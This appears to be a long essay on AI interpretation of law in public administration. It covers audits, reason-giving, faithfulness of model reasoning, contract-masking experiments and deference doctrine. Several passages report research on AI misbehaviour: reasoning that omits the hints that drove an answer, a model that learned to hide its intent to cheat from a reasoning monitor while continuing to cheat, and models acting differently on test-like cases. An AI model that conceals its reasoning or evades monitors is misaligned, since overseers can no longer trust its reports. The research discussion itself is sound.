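Many legal scholars wanted agencies to publish their source code. Kroll and colleagues thought this was often unnecessary and rarely sufficient. Published code can help tax cheats avoid an audit, and even experts struggle to predict from code what a program will do. With machine learning, the code contains the learning method but not the rule the machine learned. Even a claimant who understood all the code would not know whether the agency had used it in her case.

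One of their remedies is a cryptographic commitment. Before deciding any claims, the agency puts its model version, instructions and settings through a formula that produces a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Outsiders cannot work back from the string to the contents, and changing one word of the instructions would change the string. If Mrs Hale appeals, the agency gives the tribunal the contents and the tribunal runs the formula again. A match shows that the agency did not rewrite the instructions after publishing the string. It does not show that the agency used them on her file, so the tribunal also has to reproduce her decision.

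Kroll and colleagues apply these tools to the U.S. diversity visa lottery. In 2011 the State Department had to cancel the results because a programming error had caused about 90% of the winners to come from the first two days of applications. A process that outsiders could verify might have kept the department from telling thousands of people that they had won and then withdrawing the result.

Language models make decisions harder to reproduce. They usually pick words with some randomness, and even with that switched off, the same prompt can produce different text. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at Thinking Machines Lab sent one open model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, because the batches of requests the hardware was handling kept changing. They then changed the software so that all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more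 slowly. An agency can therefore make its decisions reproducible if it accepts slower output.

But an agency can apply a bad rule with perfect regularity. Robodebt's software averaged each person's annual income in the same way, and a tribunal could have reproduced the sums by hand. Kroll and colleagues accept this limit and treat whether a rule rests on sound reasoning as a separate problem.

### What an auditor would test

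In the simplest kind of audit, auditors feed cases into the system and study the answers without looking inside. Kroll and colleagues consider this the weakest method. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, makes a similar case for modern AI and argues that auditors also need a model's weights, its training data and the company's internal documents. For an AI interpreter, the prompt may be the most useful of these documents. If the software company had told the model to resolve every doubt against the claimant, an auditor could read that instruction in the prompt, whereas even a thousand test cases would only suggest it.

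Auditors of the agency's system would want to run at least these tests:

| Test | What the auditors do | What they can find |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded question | Describe the same household in other words, or in another order | Answers that depend on phrasing |
| Swapped parties | Exchange the claimants' names or, in a contract case, the buyer's and the seller's | Answers that depend on who is asking |
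| Known answers | Run old files that tribunals have finally decided | The error rate on settled questions |
| Log check | Compare the recorded version and prompt with the approved ones | Decisions by a system that nobody tested |

Auditors don't need an answer key to test a system by rewording or swapping details in a file. Suppose two files differ only in the claimant's name, and the system allows one claim and refuses the other. At least one of those answers is wrong, even if nobody can agree on what "live alone" means. If auditors try 1,000 such pairs and the two answers differ in 40, at least 40 of the 2,000 answers (2%) are wrong.

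The true figure could be far higher, because these tests miss every mistake the system makes consistently. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein imagine an interpreter that always favours the party with the longer name. It would be cheap and predictable. Auditors would not detect the bias by rewording the contract, but they would by swapping the names. A system that always chose the strict reading of "live alone" would pass both tests.

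To measure correctness, auditors need cases with known answers, so audits are most informative where the statute needs the least interpretation. Grimmelmann and his co-authors found models' readings unstable in their own tests, but they are more hopeful about routine work, where the facts fall into a few common patterns and there is plenty of precedent to test against. Mr Ortiz's case is like that, since nobody thinks that a dead woman has a home. Auditors have no known answer to use in Mrs Hale's case, because the dispute is about what the right answer is.

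### What 300 clean cases prove

Suppose the auditors draw 300 settled cases at random from the agency's files, and the system got every one right. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The auditors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%, but they cannot rule out lower rates. A system that passed this audit could still produce about 1,000 wrong readings in 100,000 decisions.

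When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the highest error rate that the auditors cannot rule out:

| Cases tested, with no errors | Highest error rate not ruled out | Wrong readings in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. These are upper limits, so the system's actual error rate may be much lower than the table shows. If experienced caseworkers misread 2% of files, 300 cases without an error are already decent evidence that the system does better.

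Random samples are poor at finding rare mistakes that cluster. Suppose the system misreads every file in which the lease still names a dead spouse, and that 200 files in 100,000 have such a lease. A random sample of 300 files then has about a 55% chance (0.998^300) of containing none of them. An auditor who had thought of these leases could pull ten such files and find the fault in an afternoon, but nobody at the agency had thought of them. Claimants' lawyers and tribunal members might have, so it would be sensible to ask them which files to check.

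The arithmetic also holds only if the auditors tested the version now in use. When the software company installs a new model, the 300 clean cases are evidence only about the old one. Models may also behave differently on cases that look like tests.

### Who hires the auditor, and who reads the report

Jakob Mökander and colleagues, in *Auditing Large Language Models* (2023), propose separate audits of the company that develops a model, the model before its release, and each product built on it. Mrs Hale needs an audit of the product, because the reading that lost her the supplement came from one model with one set of instructions in one benefits office. Most recent effort has gone into auditing developers and their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, suggests four levels of assurance for leading developers' safety and security claims, the highest of which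 would involve continuous checks designed to withstand deception.

The American government's current plan also concerns developers. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have now agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

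These auditors will probably not look at how models read statutes. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House wants controls that "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a reasonable priority after agents broke into other organisations' systems, but a company could keep every promise in the accord while its model misread benefit rules across the country.

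Under the accord, each company also hires its own auditor. The best evidence on that arrangement comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), in which Esther Duflo and colleagues describe a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and these auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the real ones were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors in this group became much more truthful, and the plants cut their pollution.

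The plants presumably did so because a regulator that could close them now had accurate figures. An audit of the agency's system would need to go to someone with similar power. Robodebt's officials kept the scheme running for years despite repeated legal warnings, and more audits would only have repeated those warnings.

A legislature could require the suspension of any version of the AI that fails its audit, with no discretion for the agency to keep using it. Suspension would delay the agency's work and lose the software company money, so both would have a reason to look for faults early. This would not require punishing the AI, so its feelings and finances would not matter. The weakness is that somebody must set the pass mark. The legislature can choose an acceptable error rate for settled questions, but it cannot sensibly choose one for "live alone" without first saying what the phrase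 means.

### Why courts demand reasons

An audit measures rates across many files, but Mrs Hale wants to know about her own, so she depends on the reasons in the letter. American courts have long required agencies to give reasons, and they limit whose reasons count.

*SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) concerned an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission that stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The Commission believed that earlier court decisions required the order. The Supreme Court thought the Commission had misread them, and refused to uphold the order on any other ground, because judges may assess an agency's order only on the grounds that the agency itself relied on. The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result, but this time it drew on its own experience to make the judgement that Congress had assigned to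 it. The Supreme Court upheld the second order in 1947.

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerned a rule that new cars must have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency repealed the rule because manufacturers planned to fit belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court held that the repeal was arbitrary, chiefly because the agency had never explained why it did not just require airbags. The Court said that an agency must "articulate a satisfactory explanation for its action", with a rational connection between the facts and the choice. Pasquale takes this passage from Yee-Fui Ng's book on automated government.

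In these cases, reasons let a judge check a decision without taking it over, and they give the losing side something to attack. Writing them can also make an official notice an option she has overlooked. Mrs Hale's lawyer can attack two machine-generated paragraphs as easily as two dictated ones, but when a machine produces the reasons, the official doesn't get the benefit of writing them.

Courts sometimes also ask whether the stated reasons are genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent back a decision to add a citizenship question to the census because the official explanation, better enforcement of voting rights law, appeared to be contrived. An agency that chose the strict reading of "live alone" to save money, and then had a model write a legal justification, would be doing much the same thing with less effort than any department needed before.

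### Reasons without a reasoner

Pasquale regards accountability as a kind of narrative, in which an official explains to the people affected how and why the state acted. He doesn't demand this when a camera films a car passing a red light, because a description of the scene is enough. He also accepts a computer deciding who gets a fishing licence, as long as anyone refused can soon appeal to a person. But he thinks cases that are both simple and unimportant are fairly rare. Mrs Hale's case is neither simple nor unimportant.

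In other cases Pasquale wants a human to produce the reasons, in response to the claimant's arguments. Defenders of AI drafting compare the system to a law clerk who writes a memo for a judge. Pasquale answers that a clerk has some experience of the world she applies the law to, whereas a model only predicts the next piece of text. That description undersells systems that can now work through long legal problems. He also argues that a person deciding a claim should have some grasp of what losing the money would be like. This point holds up better because it does not depend on how well the machine reasons.

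He is less convincing about the law. He reads the word "articulate" in *State Farm* as a sign that agencies must think and not merely supply a rationale. But the agency lost that case because its explanation had a gap, and American courts seldom ask what an official was thinking. Australian law gives him firmer support, through the duty in *Tickner v Chapman* to consider the material personally. He also cites a British and Australian rule, with no American equivalent, that lets people challenge an official who relied so heavily on a tool that she never used her own discretion.

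It is also hard to check whether anyone thought about a decision. Pasquale quotes Adam Samaha's doubts about "thoughtfulness audits" of officials. Rubber-stamping is hard to define and harder to verify, even random checks cost money, and the people who call for such audits often have no power to impose them.

For a long time, readers could treat a careful legal opinion as rough evidence that its author had considered the issues, because it was difficult to write one without doing so. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that a well-argued text no longer shows that legal reasoning took place, because anyone can have a language model write a persuasive opinion for either side. Their example is a request for an opinion that finds for the defendant with as many references to Steven Spielberg's films as possible.

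They add that a court decision needs a proper process as well as a good text. A correct proof would still be correct if the mathematician said it had come to him as a message from God. But if a judge said the same about an opinion, or confessed that she had let a pet octopus choose the winner, we would no longer treat it as a legal judgment, however well it read. With juries, people accept an unexplained verdict because of how the jury reached it.

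This is a strong argument against counting the two paragraphs in Mrs Hale's letter as evidence that anybody took care, but a much weaker one against reading them. Grimmelmann and his co-authors see no harm in lawyers and judges using a model to produce arguments, including arguments against their own conclusions. A tribunal could ask a model for the best two paragraphs in favour of the generous reading and set them beside the refusal. But they warn against deciding for one side because the model argued it better, since the stronger draft may not contain the strongest argument available.

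### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A model's stated reasons are faithful if they match what produced its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than its faithful reasoning, so a long explanation is not evidence of a faithful one.

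Those models are nearly two years old, and the hints were easy to use without any reasoning. Later in 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment with hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing. METR reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that the reasoning then nearly always revealed the hint. This suggests that an AI interpreter's written reasoning is more trustworthy about long chains of legal analysis than about simple influences, such as a claimant's foreign name, that could tip a close case without any analysis.

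Training can also make a model's written reasoning less candid. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. When they penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. They recommend against putting strong pressure of this kind on reasoning. An agency that marked down drafts for giving embarrassing reasons could likewise improve its letters without improving the decisions they explain.

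A refusal letter is even further removed from whatever produced the decision, because the model writes it for the claimant after working on the file. Auditors could measure the gap with Chen's method, by adding a note that the office is over budget to a set of test files and comparing the results with those for the same files without the note. Suppose refusals rise from 30% to 40%, every file refused without the note is also refused with it, and no letter mentions the budget. Then 10 of every 40 refusals with the note depended on something the letters left out, which a tribunal reading one letter at a time would not discover.

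Human judges may do no better at disclosing what influenced their decisions. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. They varied a precedent and some legally irrelevant details about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld the decision 45 percentage points more often for one defendant than for the other. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. The sample is small and the setting artificial, but the result looks similar to Chen's.

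Faithfulness may matter less than people suppose, because readers can judge reasons on their merits. Suppose Mrs Hale's letter states that nobody lives alone if another adult regularly sleeps at the address. Her lawyer can reply that this would also disqualify a woman whose paid carer stays three nights a week, and ask whether Congress could have meant that. The objection is equally good whether a machine or a judge gave the reason, and nobody needs to know where the reason came from to assess it. If the agency adopts the reason, the tribunal can also hold the agency to it when the woman with the carer applies.

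That answer works for questions a judge decides independently, which since *Loper Bright* include the meaning of most unclear statutes. It fails where Congress has left the choice to the agency, because *Chenery* then requires the agency's actual grounds, not a plausible argument that played no part in the decision. It also fails for statements that a reader cannot check from the page, such as a claim that the agency weighed the evidence about the son's flat. An official who signs such a statement falsely may lose her job, but when a model produces it, the tribunal can rely only on the logs and test results.

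### Checking reasons against the statute

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) tries to make legal reasons more like mathematical proofs, so that a computer could check them without anyone having to trust whoever wrote them. It does this for CalFresh, California's version of the federal food assistance programme. The method is "neuro-symbolic" because it combines a neural network, here a language model, with formal logic.

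OpenAI's o1 model translated the programme's rules into logical formulas, each with a citation to its source, and then translated the explanation a county had given the claimant. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, compares the explanation and the outcome with the rules. If they conflict, the solver returns a small set of provisions that cannot all be satisfied.

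In one case, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. His monthly income was $2,678.41 and the limit in the test was $2,082, so the explanation passed the solver's check. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla then changed the outcome to "eligible" and left the explanation as it was. The solver rejected the combination and flagged the income rule.

They did this with 50 appeal cases, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The solver separated matching from mismatched explanations perfectly in four categories and 90% of the time for student status. It was less precise at identifying which provision was at fault, scoring between 0.51 for income and 0.83 for citizenship, where 1 is perfect.

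The test was easy, because an explanation that a man earns too much obviously cannot justify approving him, and few agencies would make that mistake. The reversed cases did not test more realistic failures, such as a letter that applies last year's limit or ignores an exemption. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that their controlled cases leave out much of the complexity of real decisions, that errors in translating an explanation can affect the result, and that nobody has yet tried the tool inside a working agency. They also stress that it assesses only the explanation. It can therefore flag a defective letter when the refusal itself is right, or pass a letter that fits the law but gets the claimant's income wrong.

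Their most important limit for interpretation is that formulas cannot fully capture open-ended standards or discretionary judgement. To check Mrs Hale's letter, someone would first have to write a formula for "live alone". Her refusal would always pass if the formula disqualified anyone with another adult regularly sleeping at the address, but it would fail if the formula disqualified only people who shared their home with someone who had no other home. And if a language model wrote the formula, as o1 did for CalFresh, the check would depend on another AI interpreter's reading.

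The agency would at least have to choose one formula before sending any letters, and could publish it for claimants' groups to criticise. It could also have its software hold back every refusal that failed the check until a caseworker had corrected it. That would amount to a veto, which Bovens counts as a consequence, and it would stop a bad letter from a machine as reliably as one from a person. A bad formula would still get through, and the claimants it harmed would need to know which official had approved it.

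## How far expertise alone supports relying on an AI's reading

A nurse relies on a thermometer because it is accurate, even though nobody holds it to account. People rely on dictionaries and satellite navigation for much the same reason, and some judges and lawyers think people can trust an AI interpreter in this way too. On this instrument view, it does not matter that Mrs Hale's tribunal cannot summon or punish the agency's system, as long as the system reads rules at least as well as the people who would otherwise do it.

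The instrument view bases deference on expertise, one of *Chevron*'s two grounds, and drops the other, accountability. A nurse trusts a thermometer without needing to be persuaded that its reading is right. Trusting an AI in the same way goes further than *Skidmore*, which gave an agency's interpretation weight only to the extent that it was persuasive.

The best argument for relying on expertise alone is that an accurate system could prevent more errors than appeals would correct. Suppose caseworkers would wrongly refuse 1,000 of 10,000 claims and the system only 100. Even if half of those wrongly refused by caseworkers appealed and won, 500 people would still not have the money the agency owed them. Mr Ortiz, who lost his supplement because his late wife's name was still on the lease, would have a better chance with an accurate machine than with a careless official whom a tribunal could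 question.

### Judges who asked a chatbot

Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, made the best-known judicial case for this view in two concurrences, separate opinions by a judge who agrees with the result. The first was in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, where Branch (2024) wrote for the court. A landscaper had installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's backyard, and his insurer refused to defend him in a negligence suit over it. The policy covered "landscaping". The court decided the appeal without defining that word, but Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted. Both ChatGPT and Google's Bard answered yes.

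Newsom reasoned that courts want to know how ordinary people use words, and that chatbots learn from an enormous range of ordinary writing, from novels to comment threads. He also thought chatbots compared well with dictionaries, because judges rarely explain why they picked one dictionary's definition over another's, while a judge who consults a chatbot can publish the question and the full answer.

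In *United States v. Deleon*, a robber pointed a gun at a cashier, took the money and left within about a minute. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if anyone was "physically restrained". Rosenbaum (2024), writing for the court, held that the court's earlier decisions controlled the outcome. Judge Newsom agreed, but The Lawyer Mag's *US 11th Circuit judge explores AI's role in interpreting multi-word legal terms* reports that he doubted whether the phrase covers a robbery without physical contact. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each for the phrase's ordinary meaning. The answers varied a little but consistently described it as requiring tangible force, through bodily contact or some device.

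According to AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*, Newsom thought these small variations were probably like those in a survey of millions of people. Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, whom Grimmelmann and colleagues quote, reply that the variations are more like those in one person's answers to a repeated question. If so, Newsom's thirty answers are closer to a sample of three people than of thirty.

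Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, went further in a series of essays that began with *In AI We Trust* (2024). He thought using AI to find the ordinary meaning of English words should be about as controversial as using GPS for directions. He also asked Claude to decide Supreme Court cases from the briefs. Claude reached the same result as the Court in 27 of the 37 cases it had decided so far that term. Where they differed, he often found Claude more persuasive.

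People trust thermometers because somebody has checked them against known temperatures, and GPS because engineers can work out from the design of the satellites how accurate it should be. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that the amount of text a model was trained on provides no comparable reason to trust it, so its reliability has to be shown by its results. They point out that playing the entire training data to a tortoise through a loudspeaker would not make the tortoise a better authority on English.

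Newsom and Unikowsky did not have a good way of checking those results. Newsom was reassured that ChatGPT's answers matched his own impression of the words, but someone who trusts a tool only when it agrees with them learns little from it. Claude scores 73% in Unikowsky's comparison if the Supreme Court is the standard. Once he prefers Claude's answer in the other cases, readers have to trust his judgement instead of the Court's.

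### Hiding a clause and asking what it said

Arbel and Hoffman designed their experiment so that readers' interpretations could be checked against a known answer. They took signed contracts from court files, hid a clause that the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to infer it from the rest, using the hidden clause as the correct answer. They were responding to critics of their earlier work, who had argued that no experiment could show whether a model interprets a contract correctly because nobody has access to the correct interpretation.

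One contract was a booking agreement for a rapper's European tour. In the invented dispute, the rapper cancelled a show after a fall, and the booking agency still wanted its commission. Readers had to choose between full commission, partial commission, and no commission for either of two reasons. The hidden clause gave the agency full commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. The other two contracts were an injured worker's fee agreement with a law firm and a tea company's agreement to buy plastic bottles.

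Guessing would have scored 25%. The 465 members of the public scored 55%, the 77 law students did slightly better, and the 48 lawyers and judges scored 59%. Six models averaged 88%. Claude Opus 4.6 got every answer right, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 and GPT-5.4 scored between 88% and 97%, Qwen 3.6 scored 82%, and GLM 5.1 scored 70%.

The bottle contract was the hardest for the models. A hidden clause required the tea company to pay for bottles the supplier had made because of a forecast, even without a purchase order. Lawyers did worse on this than the public, mostly because they assumed the more usual arrangement, in which the buyer pays only for what it has formally ordered. The models were right in 84 of 120 runs. But in all 84, they gave the wrong answer to a follow-up question about what price the supplier could charge, and in 81 of those they chose the price printed elsewhere in the contract.

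Much of the models' success came from general knowledge of what such contracts usually contain. Given only a contract's title and the dispute, they scored 68%, more than the lawyers scored with the full text. On the booking agreement, however, their accuracy without the text was barely better than chance. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, accuracy fell to 60%, and they thought the models relied too heavily on their initial expectations.

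Three contracts are a small sample, so Arbel and Hoffman repeated the test on 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed with the US securities regulator in 2026. The same six models averaged 87% accuracy, ranging from 98% on promissory notes to 61% on indemnification provisions. They were right 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or market rule, but only 60% of the time when it reversed that rule. These last two figures are approximate because a model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual.

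Arbel and Hoffman point out that the models' 60% still beats every group of people they tested. That comparison makes the models look better than it should, because the people read only the first three contracts, and the lawyers' 59% on those is nearly the same.

All six models also got the same five contracts wrong, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. If the models had made mistakes independently, each at a rate of 13%, the chance of all six getting any particular contract wrong would have been about 1 in 200,000 (0.13⁶). Each of the five hidden clauses seems to have reversed a usual rule. One let a licensee pass its rights to anyone without the licensor's consent.

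An agency that asked a second model to check the first would therefore learn less than it might expect. If both models gave the same reading of an ordinary clause, they would probably be right, but they could easily make the same mistake on an unusual clause, where the agency most needs the check.

Multiple-choice questions may make the task easier, so a further test on 145 agreements asked the models to answer yes or no about who should win and to reconstruct the hidden clause. On the disputes that models mostly got wrong without the contract, reading it raised their accuracy about the winner from 26% to 49%, which is still no better than chance. Another model graded the reconstructions and marked 53% correct when the models had seen only the dispute and 61% when they had also read the contract.

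Hidden clauses also differ somewhat from real gaps, because a clause that the parties wrote can leave traces elsewhere in the document. Under another section of the booking agreement, a cancellation does not affect the agency's right to commission. That nearly reveals the answer, although only 32% of the public got it right. Arbel and Hoffman admit they do not know whether the terms parties leave out are stranger than the ones they write down. Even so, the experiment refutes the claim that nobody can test a model's reading of a contract. When a deal is fairly conventional, the models are very good at working out what the parties agreed.

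### The same question in other words

An AI relied on for its expertise, like a thermometer, should also give consistent readings. Grimmelmann and colleagues tested this with a case study from Arbel and Hoffman's earlier work. Under a prenuptial agreement, millions of dollars depended on how long the marriage had lasted when one spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again years later. Asked which filing counted, one OpenAI model gave the word "second" a probability of about 95%, while a later version gave "first" more than twice the probability of "second". The later version's answer also depended on how its sentence began. "First" was more probable in "the … filing", but "second" was five times as probable as "first" in "the date of the … filing".

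Grimmelmann and colleagues also identified four ways of putting a number on a model's confidence. A researcher can ask the model for a percentage, look up the probability it assigns to a particular next word, average many ratings out of 100, or reword a yes-or-no question 20 times and count the answers. These methods measure different things. GPT-4 had estimated a 90% chance that policyholders would expect their insurance to cover a burglary. But when they looked at the model's internal probabilities, they found only about a 54% chance that it would write "90%". A judge could defend either figure as a measure of the model's confidence.

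Jonathan Choi studied sensitivity to wording on a larger scale in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*. He tested 2,000 rewordings of each of five contract disputes and concluded that models' judgements depend heavily on phrasing, the choice of model and how researchers process the output. Arbel and Hoffman reanalysed his figures to see how often GPT-4.1's verdict changed, since a shift from 80% to 70% confidence would not alter who wins. The verdict changed in at most 3% of rewordings for two disputes, 2% to 9% for another, and roughly 30% to 50% for the remaining two.

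The recalculation weakens Choi's conclusion without overturning it. GPT-4.1's answers were steady in three disputes and almost evenly split in two, and all five came from hard appeals. An agency could run each file through fifty rewordings and send it to a caseworker if the answer changed. That would catch many close cases, but not errors the model makes consistently. The results also depend on how confidence is measured. For one of the five disputes, Arbel and Hoffman found that one of Choi's measures implied a changed verdict in at least 28% of rewordings, and another in at most 3.5%.

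Their other reply is that people disagree too. In Choi's study, three models missed the average human answer on questions about ordinary meaning by 20 to 24 percentage points, while a typical person missed it by 21 to 23. A model was therefore about as good a guide to what people think as one person picked at random. That is a fair answer to a judge who relies on her own sense of what words mean, but it is disappointing for a tool that has supposedly learned from the usage of millions. Chief Justice Roberts once suggested in a hearing that the most useful method might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. The average of such a poll would usually be within a few points of the average for all speakers.

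*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared models with a survey of this kind, in which 1,338 Americans had judged whether insurance policies covered the losses in 138 invented disputes. One dispute was over whether a navigation device in a car was a car "accessory". Purushothama and colleagues put the same disputes to GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models, wording the question in nine ways. Some versions swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", and others asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered. Small changes like these could reverse a model's answer, and the models' agreement with people was moderate at best.

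The method may understate what models can do, because it used the probabilities for the first word of the answer, which left no room for reasoning. Purushothama and colleagues found by hand-checking that this worked better than extracting verdicts from the models' written replies, but a judge would more likely let a model reason before answering.

The age of the models makes the evidence harder to weigh:

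| Test | Models | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden contract clauses | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.6, GLM 5.1 | The clause the parties signed |
| Average human answers | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Survey responses |
| Insurance disputes | GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models | Survey responses |
| Prenuptial agreement | Mostly GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 models | The models' other answers |

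The newest models tested gave the most favourable results, and developers have since released stronger ones. Some of the sceptics' examples are probably out of date, such as GPT-3.5 choosing option A regardless of its content. But the newest models answered different questions from the older ones, so the improvement may partly reflect an easier task. There is also some evidence that models are still sensitive to wording. In the test on 145 agreements, the models' answers were inconsistent about 15% of the time when the question changed from whether one side should win to whether the other should.

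### Where several readings are permissible

These tests of accuracy need a standard to check against, such as a signed clause or a survey. As with audits, the agency has such a standard for files like Mr Ortiz's but not for Mrs Hale's, because both readings of "live alone" are defensible.

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles such a question by supplying only one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the people who would normally argue about its meaning. They distinguish ambiguous terms, which have separate meanings, from vague ones, which have unclear boundaries. "Live alone" is both ambiguous and vague. It could refer to who has a home at the address or to who sleeps there, and if it refers to sleeping, nobody can say exactly how many nights a week are too many.

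Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that people and institutions also have to settle on one meaning for a term, and that a model often must do so to be useful. They worry more about models because one model can settle a term's meaning for huge numbers of people, who may treat its polished answer as final and have no procedure for contesting it. Their paper gives examples of these risks but does not measure them. In one example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts".

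They also warn that a model can substitute its own values for the user's and present the result as neutral. People can also use a model to present their own values as neutral. Unikowsky proposed letting AI decide veterans' benefit claims, with a possible right of appeal to a human judge. If the AI proved too strict, officials could adjust its instructions until a satisfactory percentage of veterans received benefits. Its decisions would then reflect the percentage officials wanted, so they would not be a neutral measure of who qualifies. The right percentage depends on how generous the programme should be, which the AI's skill at reading the rules cannot settle.

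Expertise may still matter when several readings are permissible. The *Loper Bright* majority held that a statute has a single best meaning even when it is hard to find. If so, a model's record on settled questions might be evidence about unsettled ones, just as patients trust a doctor with a new case because of her record on old ones. That inference is reasonable up to a point, but a good record on easy questions can be a poor guide to hard ones. In the masking experiment, accuracy fell from 94% to 60% when the answer departed from convention, and nobody could measure how far it had fallen for "live alone".

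Newsom could object that ordinary meaning is a fact that a good enough instrument would measure. Suppose 60 out of 100 people would say that Mrs Hale lives alone, and a model predicts exactly that. The prediction is accurate, but it does not show whether 60% is enough. A judge might treat the majority's usage as the law, or conclude that a phrase on which 40% disagree is unclear and look to the statute's purpose. That choice depends on how statutes should be interpreted, which a survey cannot determine.

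Arbel and Hoffman accept a similar limit for contracts. If the parties left a point vague because they could not agree on it, there is no shared intention for a model to recover. Legislators often leave points vague for the same reason. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that masking might work for statutes, and one could hide a benefits act's definition from models and ask them to predict it. A good score would show that the models can predict what legislatures write, but if Congress decided nothing about what "live alone" means, there would still be no decision for them to recover.

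Expertise can still help a good deal before anyone has to choose a reading. A model could rule out readings that the statute's other sections contradict. For each remaining reading, it could estimate how many people would lose the supplement, how much money the agency would save, and how often caseworkers would have to ask claimants who slept where. The agency could later check these estimates against what happened.

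Sometimes the estimates would nearly settle which reading to choose. If the strict reading saved $40 million a year but cost $45 million in home visits and appeals, few people would still defend it. But if it saved $40 million after all costs and took the supplement from 9,000 people, an expert could be right about both numbers and still have no special authority to say whether the saving was worth the loss. An AI might be wiser than officials about that too, but to test this, the agency would first have to agree on how much the saving should count against the loss, which is what people disagree about.

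Consistency is a better reason to let the system choose among the permissible readings. If half the caseworkers read the phrase strictly and half generously, two claimants in identical homes could get different results, and a single reading would be fairer. But the agency could achieve this without an expert by choosing a reading itself and instructing every caseworker to follow it.

In a case like Mrs Hale's, the system could set out both readings and their likely effects, and leave the conclusion blank for an official to complete. The draft the caseworker signed gave one reading, with two paragraphs in its favour, and did not indicate that another was possible.

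## Whether deference to an AI's reading can rest on accountability

*Chevron* based deference on expertise and accountability. Expertise does not justify deferring to a choice between two permissible readings, which leaves accountability. Suppose the system had set out both readings of "live alone" and left the conclusion blank, and the head of the agency had filled in the strict one. If Congress had given her the power to define the phrase, a judge who preferred the generous reading would still have had a good reason to accept hers, because she answers for it to the President and, through him, to the voters. In fact, the system picked the reading and a caseworker signed the letter.

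Accountability still matters as a ground for deference after *Loper Bright* where a statute gives an agency discretion. In *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, Hickman and Wildermuth (2025) write that the more restrained review the Supreme Court prescribed for such statutes arguably echoes *Chevron*, which it overruled. A court applying this review needs to know whether the agency made a choice at all.

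### Who made the choice

The argument against resting deference to an AI's reading on accountability has five steps:

1. Accountability is a reason to accept one permissible reading over another only if somebody answerable chose it.
2. When an AI system produces a reading, an answerable official either adopts it as her own choice or does not.
3. If she adopts it, the court defers to her, and would defer just as much if she had got the idea from a clerk or a lobbyist.
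4. If she does not adopt it, nobody answerable chose it, and accountability gives the court no reason to defer.
5. Either way, the AI's part in the matter adds nothing to the case for deference except whatever its expertise is worth.

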